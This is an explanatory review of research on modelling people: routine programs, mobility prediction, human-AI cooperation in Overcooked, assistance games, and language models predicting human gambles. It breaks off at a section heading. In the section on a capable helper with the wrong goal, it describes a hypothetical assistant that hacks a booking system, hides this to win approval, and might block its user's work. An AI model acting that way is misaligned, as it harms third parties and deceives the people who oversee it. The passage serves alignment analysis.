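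All of these results depend on labels from the simulator, which were available because the researchers had programmed the agents' preferences and beliefs. The labels fill the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, but real location data has none. Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as past destinations as evidence of desires and changes of route after an announced disruption as evidence of beliefs. Using these substitutes again requires assumptions about how people plan. For example, someone who drives to work every morning would appear to want to be there, even if she hates her job. Doering and colleagues also warn that a company or government could use a working version to predict dissent or illness from people's movements.

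### Routines as short programs

Jha and colleagues point out that when someone steps into a crosswalk, you can predict from the usual script that she will cross, without knowing where she is ultimately going or what she believes. Uber's test car had a fixed list of such scripts, which left out jaywalking. Jha and colleagues' system, ROTE, instead writes new scripts to fit the behaviour it observes.

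ROTE gives a language model a record of what an agent observed and did, and has it generate about 30 short Python programs that could have produced those actions. A program might make the agent walk left until it reaches a wall, then right until it reaches another. Each program can track the agent's current stage in the routine, but it does not have to represent what the agent wants or believes. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, much as inverse planning weights goals. The prior for each program is the probability that the language model assigned to its text.

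Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is an assumed error rate, and divides ε equally among the other actions. If an agent can step in any of four directions or stand still, and ε is 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four has 0.1/4 = 0.025.

Suppose a robot is watching a security guard walk left along a corridor, and it has two candidate programs for him. In one, he walks to the end and turns round. In the other, he walks to the kitchen and waits there. Both programs predict the same steps as far as the kitchen door, so those steps don't change their relative weights. If he then continues past the door, that step has a probability of 0.9 under the patrol program and 0.025 under the kitchen program, which multiplies the odds in favour of the patrol program by 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the two programs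 were equally likely before, the patrol program now has a probability of 36/37, or about 97 per cent. A pause to tie his shoelace would not rule out the patrol program, because every action has some probability under every program.

### Testing the programs on scripted agents, people and household robots

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for agents to follow, such as patrolling the edge or carrying green blocks into a corner. For a second test, they asked ten people to act out the same scripts without seeing the code. The third test used a household simulator in which a language model controlled a robot assistant. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", the assistant would use next.

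They compared ROTE with AutoToM, the inverse-planning system that lets a language model choose the variables, and with asking a language model what would happen next. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly with whichever of three small language models worked best for it. In the grid, the methods had to predict several steps ahead.

| Method | Scripted agents | People acting out scripts | Household assistant |
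|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52 | 33 | 54 |
| Asking a language model | 34 | 18 | 33 |
| AutoToM | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Random guess | 17 | 17 | 5 |

ROTE clearly predicted better than a language model alone, and it also beat a network trained to imitate the agents. AutoToM did little or no better than guessing, and with two of the three language models it scored zero in every test. The small language models probably could not run AutoToM properly, so its low scores are weak evidence that routines predict behaviour better than goals do.

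Another 25 people watched the human players' first 20 moves and tried to predict the next five. These observers were about as accurate as ROTE, even though they had first seen three other examples of each player's behaviour. ROTE did better on repetitive scripts such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The observers were much better at predicting a player who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, though they also did better on one routine, a clockwise patrol. These results probably overstate how well ROTE would predict people in everyday life, because the players were following scripts the researchers had given them.

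Predicting with routines is faster over many steps. ROTE's first prediction takes longer than asking a language model directly, because it has to write and weight the programs. It can then rerun the code for each further step, whereas the other methods that use language models have to generate new text every time.

A programmer can read ROTE's programs, but they may still be wrong. In an optional first step, ROTE prompts the language model to summarise the agent's behaviour in words. One summary described an agent on patrol as exploring at random with no strategy. The summary is readable and sounds plausible, but someone who knew the building would have recognised the patrol.

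A program can also include goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers Python programs that describe a demonstrator's subgoals, the order of the steps and any constraints on them. It then uses a planner with limited rationality to test how well each program explains the demonstration. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's theory of mind is like a programming language. Its example is memo, a language that scientists already use to model social reasoning, which has built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A memo program can represent one person's beliefs about what another wants, and a programmer can write a new program for each situation. This would help with the main limitation of the simulated town, where the network can represent only whether someone believes each of 24 places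 is open, but a person or another system still has to decide what to put in the program.

### When a person's reasons change

People's routines depend on reasons that can disappear, such as a job in a certain building. Jha and colleagues found that ROTE's programs still worked after an agent moved to a different grid, though with some loss of accuracy. ROTE also beat the other methods there without writing any new programs. But the agent was following the same script in both grids, so the test didn't show how well the programs would work if the agent's reasons changed.

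Real location data provides more direct evidence. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2024) used GPS records from Boston, New York and Seattle in early 2020 to predict where people would go next. One of its predictors used only how often a person had made each move before. Its top five guesses included the true destination about 97 per cent of the time when a day's trips closely resembled earlier ones, and 0 per cent of the time for the least familiar trips. This failure is partly inevitable, because the predictor has no information about moves the person has never made.

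A second predictor used the movements of everyone in the city and correctly predicted 40 to 47 per cent of the least familiar trips. Bontorin and colleagues then combined the two, relying more on the crowd when a person's next move was hard to predict from her own history. As the pandemic gave people new reasons to change their routines, the accuracy of the personal-history predictor in New York fell from 48 per cent in March and April to 29 per cent in July and August. The crowd predictor's accuracy fell only from 54 to 52 per cent, and the combined predictor's fell from 66 to 57 per cent.

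This shows that personal routines can become a poor guide when circumstances change. It does not show that goals would have been a better guide, because none of these predictors represented goals and the crowd's routines made up for much of the loss. ROTE's programs are more flexible than a table of past moves, since they can include instructions such as turning back at a closed road. But to write that instruction, the language model would have to anticipate a closure or have observations of the person responding to one.

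Standard tests can hide this weakness. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (2022) examined five common datasets that researchers had split at random into training and test data. In 43 to 72 per cent of the test trajectories, at least half of the points overlapped with trajectories in the training data. A predictor that memorises routines can therefore score well even if it can't predict where someone will go on the day they change jobs.

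Doering and colleagues' network lost little accuracy when familiar agents held combinations of false beliefs that had not appeared in training. Halfway through the route, its accuracy was 34.4 per cent for these new combinations and 36.3 per cent for familiar ones. But the simulated agents always act on their current beliefs and preferences, so a model that assumes this has an advantage it might not have with people.

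People often continue a routine after the reason for it is gone. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained ones continued. Habits require little computation because they rely on what has worked before, but they adapt slowly when circumstances change.

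Human observers tend to underestimate this effect. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the same route home from work either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86 per cent predicted the same. In a virtual-maze study they cite, most people who had repeated a route nine times then missed half of the shortcuts that became available. A goal-based model that made the same predictions as the observers would probably have overestimated the chance of the person taking the shortcut.

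Lowering beta would not fix this mistake. Noisy rationality would then predict that the commuter more often picks a worse route at random, whereas someone with a habit takes the same old route every day. In a follow-up experiment that mentioned habits explicitly, participants thought the commuter was more likely to ignore the shortcut the longer she had used the old route, but the probability levelled off at around 50 per cent. Neither Doering's network nor ROTE could make that adjustment as tested, because the network learned from agents without habits and ROTE based its programs on a short stretch of behaviour.

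## Cooperation games and wrong models of the partner

An AI system that works with a person acts on its predictions of what she will do, so its mistakes can waste her time. By contrast, a system that only predicts a commuter's route does her no harm when it is wrong, because she still goes home her own way. Cooperative games are convenient for studying the effect of mistakes on joint work, because the score measures how well a person and an AI agent worked together.

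### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns them a shared reward of 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The game's five kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that the players easily collide, and in another neither player can serve a soup alone.

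The researchers first trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing many games with a copy of itself. Self-play had already produced programs that beat human experts at Go without training with people. But a wrong assumption about the other player does more harm in a cooperative game. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, its move should earn 3 points but earns 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent's move would earn both players 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner does something else and they get 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

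An agent trained by self-play has only practised with partners that share its habits, so its behaviour only suits partners like that. In a cooking game with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. When a person began filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

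### Training with an imitation of people

To prepare an agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a small network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. This human model does not represent goals or beliefs separately. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same place. They then trained a new agent to cook alongside it. They trained a second clone on the other half of the recordings and used it as a simulated person for testing.

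When paired with the simulated person, the self-play agents scored far lower than when paired with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the cloned human scored much higher.

Agents that planned carefully still did badly when they had the wrong model of their partner. One agent computed the best joint plan for both players and revised it after every step. It worked very well with a copy of itself but badly with the simulated person, apparently because it expected perfect movement and people play much more slowly. A planner with an exact model of the simulated person did better. A planner that used the other clone as its model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same kind of recordings. The loops were partly a side effect of the test, which removed all randomness from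 the players to make planning feasible.

Each of sixty people then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the cloned human scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best self-play method in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, its lead over ordinary self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

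The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, they learned which way the self-play agent always carried its soup and kept clear. The clone could not adapt like this, so an agent trained with it could not learn that people do.

### Training with varied partners instead

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The clone behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it might simply have exposed the new agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

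Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a variety of training partners can be very effective on its own. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), starts by training 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that some might learn to pass on the left and others on the right. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it plays very badly, again when it earns half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved partners, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

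Including the unskilled partners in training greatly improved the agents' results. With a simulated person, agents trained this way delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

In a test with 114 people, FCP scored significantly higher than self-play and than Carroll's method, and people preferred it as a partner. It also used the two pots about as evenly as people did. However, Strouse and colleagues trained their cloned human on about a third as much recorded play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues did, so a better human model might have beaten FCP.

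Banerjee and colleagues cite the 2019 experiments as evidence that agents trained in self-play or in populations cooperate poorly with people. Agents trained together in a population learn from each other and tend to develop the same habits. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents separately, which preserved the differences between them.

FCP needs no human data, but it still relies on assumptions about people. Every partner in its pool tries to earn the same reward, with varying skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. The FCP agent adds onions anyway, which produces a worthless mixture. This is misspecification, because no cook in the pool prefers tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP requires a known, fixed reward and does not infer people's preferences.

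### Tests with people in 2025 and 2026

Later methods are designed to produce more useful kinds of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in which an agent built with one such method did better in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses. They look for partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A search for the agent's lowest scores would mostly find partners that stand in a corner, but these have no regret because they score nothing even with their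 copies. A network trained only on cooperative play generates the candidate partners, which prevents the search from producing ones that sabotage the game.

Forty people played with this agent and five others, including one trained by Carroll's method. In one kitchen, this agent's score did not differ significantly from that of an earlier method that picked generated partners at random. In a harder kitchen, where players could make either onion or tomato soup, it scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best.

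Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchen as well as the partner during training. Carroll and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019, because an agent that has to cook in any kitchen cannot rely on habits that suit only one. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than five other agents, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for each.

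The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some implicit model of what its partner will do. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and the researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. These estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. The agent uses this information when it plays. With a skilled simulated partner, it tends to put its onion in the nearest pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it is more likely to walk to a fuller pot and complete a soup itself.

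| Test with people | Participants | Included an agent trained with a cloned human | Training of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | Yes | A cloned human |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | Yes | Separately trained partners of varying skill |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | Yes | Generated partners chosen to expose weaknesses |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 73 | No | Varied partners in varied kitchens |

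Agents trained with varied partners have therefore outperformed agents trained with cloned humans when all players share a goal. But the clones in the first two tests were built from a handful of games per kitchen, and the 2026 test did not include a clone, so it is unclear how an agent trained with a good human model would compare.

### Helping without knowing the goal

In Overcooked, the agent knows from the start that soup earns points. A household robot usually has to work out what its owner wants while it is already helping. An assistance game represents this as a game for two players who share a reward, although only the human knows what earns it. At each step, both players act and receive

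R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant (the R stands for "robot"), and θ describes the goal. The human's choices can depend on θ. The assistant sees only the situation and what both players have done so far, so it has to infer θ from the human's actions, as in inverse planning. But it also has to decide whether to help now or wait until it knows more.

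Researchers have studied such games since at least 2014, mostly with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to about 10^400 possible goals. Its assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

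AssistanceZero uses a network to estimate, for every position, the probability of each type of block, because no program could list 10^400 houses and apply Bayes' rule to each. If the network gives wood a 70 per cent probability in an empty position, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40 per cent, it is worth −0.2, so the assistant would do better to wait. The same network predicts the human's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing a move, much as a chess program does.

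Separating prediction from action was important. A standard learning method that had to pick up both skills from the score alone learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. Even after extensive tuning, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

### Choosing a human model for the assistant

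The assistant needed millions of practice moves, far more than people could provide, so Laidlaw and colleagues simulated its partner. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers compared eight models of the human partner. Two were trained to build as well as possible without human data, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated the recordings, using the sessions with a helper, those without, or both. The last three, called piKL models, each combined one of these imitation models with a search for actions that would help finish the house.

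The table compares the two models that used no human data to the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what people did.

| Builder | Prediction error for people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational model | 12.23 | 99 |
| Planning model (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100 |
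| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75 |
| People | – | 80 |

The two models without human data built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted people's actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell far behind. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building pace close to people's, partly because the researchers had tuned it to match.

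They trained one assistant with each of the eight builder models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two models that used no human data did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. The comparison somewhat favours imitation, since six of the eight builder models were based on it. Only an assistant trained with a piKL model later worked with people, so nobody has tested whether people would rank the assistants in the same order.

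Sixteen participants each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. They rated each helper's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 4.0 for an expert human helper, and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the others.

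The study is small, but it suggests that a modest amount of human data is valuable when the assistant doesn't know its partner's goal. An Overcooked agent can adapt to a stranger's movements without knowing why she makes them. An assistant that helps someone build has to know how people with different plans would act, and training with varied partners doesn't teach it this unless their actions reveal their goals in roughly the way people's do.

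### A capable helper with the wrong goal

Mistakes in these games lose the players a few soups or blocks. Dragan (2024), who co-wrote both the 2019 Overcooked paper and *AssistanceZero*, describes a more serious danger in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. It concerns AI systems that learn their goals from people's feedback. If such a system has a wrong model of how feedback relates to what people want, it learns a slightly wrong goal. This may do little harm while the system is weak, but a more capable system can achieve that goal in new ways that people would hate.

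Suppose you ask an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. It hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with yours. You see the reservation and give the assistant a thumbs up, which you would not do if you knew how it got the table. The feedback rewards the hack because the training method treats your approval as informed.

A common objection is that an assistant clever enough to hack the restaurant would also know you would disapprove. Dragan agrees that it probably would, but her concern is that training rewards the assistant for approval, not for acting on that knowledge. If it pursues a goal it can predict people would object to, it also has an incentive to hide what it is doing.

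The Overcooked experiments support only part of this argument. They show that optimising for the wrong partner can produce behaviour that fails with people, but the self-play agents had the right goal and were just bad at cooperating. The tomato soup case fits the argument better because the agent skilfully pursued a goal its partner did not share. Neither case involved deception or an agent that could predict its partner's objections.

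Assistance games address one cause of the problem. During training, the assistant's score depends on the simulated person's actual goal, so tricking that person into approving doesn't raise it. The designers still have to define the score correctly. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for the blocks it placed or broke itself, hoping to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might stop the human from building so it could do the work itself.

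The assistant also remains uncertain about the goal. Dragan considers this important, because a system that knows it has seen too little evidence need not jump to conclusions. But she points out that uncertainty does not help when feedback is systematically biased. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want walls three or four blocks high. It builds them three high and assumes that the user would correct a mistake 90 per cent of the time. If she says nothing, its estimate of the probability that she wants three rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91 per cent. If she says nothing a second time, it rises to 99 per cent. If she wants four but never notices wall height, the assistant has become almost certain of the wrong answer.

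The Minecraft study could reveal little about this problem because participants saw the plan displayed over the building site and could easily spot mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. This would remove some of the reward for fooling the user. But the simulated user might notice problems that people miss, and the judge would penalise the restaurant hack only if it identified the hack and counted it as a failure.

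In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent must recognise when its representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach it. The building assistant would then need to allow that the user may not have looked at the walls. Her silence would be weaker evidence, and the assistant would have a reason to ask.

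## Language models predicting people's gambles

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could simulate the user during training, but this depends on how accurately the model predicts people's behavior. Choices between gambles are a good test because the odds and prizes are explicit and psychologists have recorded what thousands of people chose.

Researchers can ask a language model which gamble it would take, tell it to answer as a certain kind of person, or ask it to predict what people will do. The results of these three tasks are easy to confuse. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly separates simulating people from making decisions on one's own behalf. A model that gives financial advice should perhaps choose differently from most people, but if it predicts that clients will choose as it does, it models them poorly.

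### How a rational prediction goes wrong

Suppose machine A always pays $50, while machine B pays $110 half the time and nothing otherwise. Many people would choose A, even though B has the higher expected value (0.5 × $110 = $55). A predictor that assumes people maximise expected value will wrongly predict that everyone picks B. If someone values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less to her, A is worth √50 ≈ 7.1 to her and B is worth 0.5 × √110 ≈ 5.2.

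Assuming noisy rationality doesn't fix this if the model still measures value in expected dollars. The probability of choosing B is then 1/(1 + e^(−5 × beta)), which is 0.5 when beta is zero and rises as beta increases. If 70 per cent of people choose A, no beta of zero or more can reproduce that.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 9,831 problems of this kind from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. The prompt described two gambling machines and asked which one a person would choose. One version made the model answer immediately, and the other had it reason step by step first. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the expected-value rule and with people's actual choices.

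| Model | Rule, immediate answer | Rule, with reasoning | People, immediate answer | People, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions of them. These correlations imply that GPT-4o predicted the lower-value machine in about 3 per cent of problems, while most people chose it in about 26 per cent. The conversion assumes that both sets of yes-or-no answers being compared are evenly balanced, in which case their correlation is 1 minus twice the share of answers that differ. The error figures in the paper fit this formula.

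The 0.61 is not comparable with the 0.48, because it uses the exact share of people who chose each machine. Since GPT-4o's predictions were almost identical to the rule's, the rule alone would presumably have predicted people's choices about as well.

When the models answered without reasoning, their predictions did not closely match either the rule or people's choices. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which people are roughly rational most of the time but sometimes ignore probabilities, treating a 1 per cent chance the same as a 50 per cent chance.

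With reasoning, GPT-4o exaggerates people's wish for money and leaves out their feelings about risk, so its picture of them is a caricature in the sense used earlier. It could represent a less rational chooser, though. When it was asked to predict a monkey's choices, the correlation between its predictions and the rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and their correlation with *human* choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63.

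The prompt may have encouraged the caricature by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received." It also said that participants would get 10 per cent of their winnings as a bonus, and no bonus if they lost, so expected value is a doubtful standard for judging gambles with possible losses. Suppose one machine pays a certain $5, and the other is equally likely to win $12 or lose $4. The first has the higher expected value, $5 against $4, but the second has the higher expected bonus, 60 cents against 50. Some choices that look irrational may therefore have been sensible.

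Liu and colleagues also asked the models to choose for themselves. They describe this as simulating a participant, but they only asked "Which machine do you choose?" and never told the model to act like a person. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the rule, so it predicted that people would choose almost exactly as it did.

### Sharing people's theory of other people

The same models did much better, by one measure, at inferring preferences from choices. Liu and colleagues used an existing experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Someone who takes a bag with one black candy over a bag with four other colours probably likes black a lot, but taking the only bag available is no evidence of a preference.

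The language models compared the choices two at a time, which took 1,081 comparisons per ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. The ranking from a Bayesian model that assumes noisy rationality had a correlation of 0.95 with GPT-4o's ranking and 0.98 with the human ranking. In a version with electric shocks, where choosing one shock over four doesn't indicate liking it, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87.

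GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do but predicted them badly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to expect others to be more rational than they are, which also appeared in Gershman's commuter experiment. If a language model makes the same mistake about people as its users do, they will find its interpretations perceptive. Developers therefore won't find the fault by asking users whether a chatbot understands people, and need to compare its predictions with records of what people did.

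This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Like Baker's task with animated aliens, the candy task has no correct answers, so agreement could reflect a shared mistake or a shared sensible method. Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict choices in the 9,831 gambles. They cite an earlier study in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were. People in that study still got the direction right, expecting cautious people to be cautious but less so. It is unclear whether people's predictions would have come as close to the expected-value rule as GPT-4o's did.

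### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. Tests of newer models mostly measure the models' own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.86 to 1, while those of the conversational models correlated with it at below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest among the leading models, but its choices correlated with people's at only 0.42. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed in their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes most of the difference between the two groups.

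The gambles came from only three basic pairs, similar to classic ones that lead people to depart from expected value, so they probably exaggerate the difference between people and the reasoning models. But the models' tendency to follow expected value also appears in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). There, GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of the gambles that were worth more than a sure payment and 3 per cent of those that were worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84 and 11 per cent.

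These results don't show what newer models predict about people. The closest thing to a rerun of the prediction task is in Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including choices13k. The models estimated what share of a group would give each answer. In simplified form, the score is

100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the sure $50. A prediction of an even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60 per cent is off by 10 and scores 50, while one that predicts everyone will gamble is off by 70 and scores −250. Even a prediction that everyone will take the $50 scores −50, so the measure severely penalizes predictions that ignore differences between people.

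Across all the datasets, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41. The leading models did worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas than on ordinary survey questions. Extra reasoning lowered Claude's score to 39 and GPT-4.1's from 35 to 33, but raised o4-mini's from 28 to 29. Hu and colleagues suspect extra reasoning makes the models deliberate too rationally about choices people make by rules of thumb. Their explanation fits the earlier results, but the reasoning comparison covers all 20 datasets and does not isolate gambles.

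### Guessing how other players will think

In a strategic game, a player's best move depends on her model of the other players. In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so you should pick 33. If they all reason this way and pick 33, you should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, which is the Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing their number when everyone else picks zero.

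Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave the game to five language models under the same conditions as earlier experiments with people. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models played "too smart" and lost. The numbers only partly support this summary. The table gives average guesses against 17 undergraduates.

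| Player | Target: half the average | Target: two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Best guess, given the students' average | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Alekseenko and colleagues call the models more sophisticated than the students because they guessed lower. But a model that predicted the students perfectly would also have guessed lower than them, since it would have aimed at half or two thirds of their average. In the first game, Claude's guess was nearly right, and the two GPT models guessed too high, as if they underestimated the students. Llama 4 clearly overestimated its opponents in both games. All five models did so in the second game, although the GPT models' guesses were close to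 right.

The prompt also mixed the three questions. It described the model's opponents, stated that the model had the same skills and intelligence as them, and asked for its number. Claude's 12.7 is an excellent guess for beating the students but a poor one for behaving like a student.

The models were also not consistently clever. When two players each choose a number and aim for two thirds of the average, the lower number is always closer to the target, so choosing zero can never lose. None of the 500 answers in the two-player games explained this.

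*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies and finds a similar gap in a wider set of games, with language models usually fairer than people, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot, people's contributions fell over time while the models' stayed level or rose. Predictions of people based on how these models play would therefore be too cooperative as well as too logical.

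Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, studied language models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models switched strategies after good or bad results, as people do, but they did so more rigidly and responded less to changes in the game.

People also have an exaggerated picture of language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people chose significantly lower numbers in a beauty contest game when playing against language models than when playing against other people.

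### Copying human biases

Some studies have found that language models have the same biases as people, which seems to contradict the results above. In many of these studies, the model makes its own choices in famous experiments. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most now take the gamble, although the final amounts are the same in both versions.

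Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences like this one. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. On questions about probability and evidence, the larger models gave more rational answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. The models tested are now old. The questions are also well known, so the answers may partly reflect what the models had read about the experiments. Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of classic gambles for this reason.

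Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested such copying directly with GPT-4o and the open model Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would choose the larger amount in either currency, so this choice doesn't show which currency they like. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices.

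In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One summary reported that people weighed losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The stronger the reported bias, the more loss-averse the models' own choices became, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which they might reasonably have taken as an instruction to choose as the people in the study did.

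A language model may reproduce a published bias without correctly predicting when people show it. For example, a model trained on texts about loss aversion could predict it in everyone, including the many people who willingly take small fair bets. This would oversimplify people, as assuming that they are perfectly rational does.

### Training a model on people's choices

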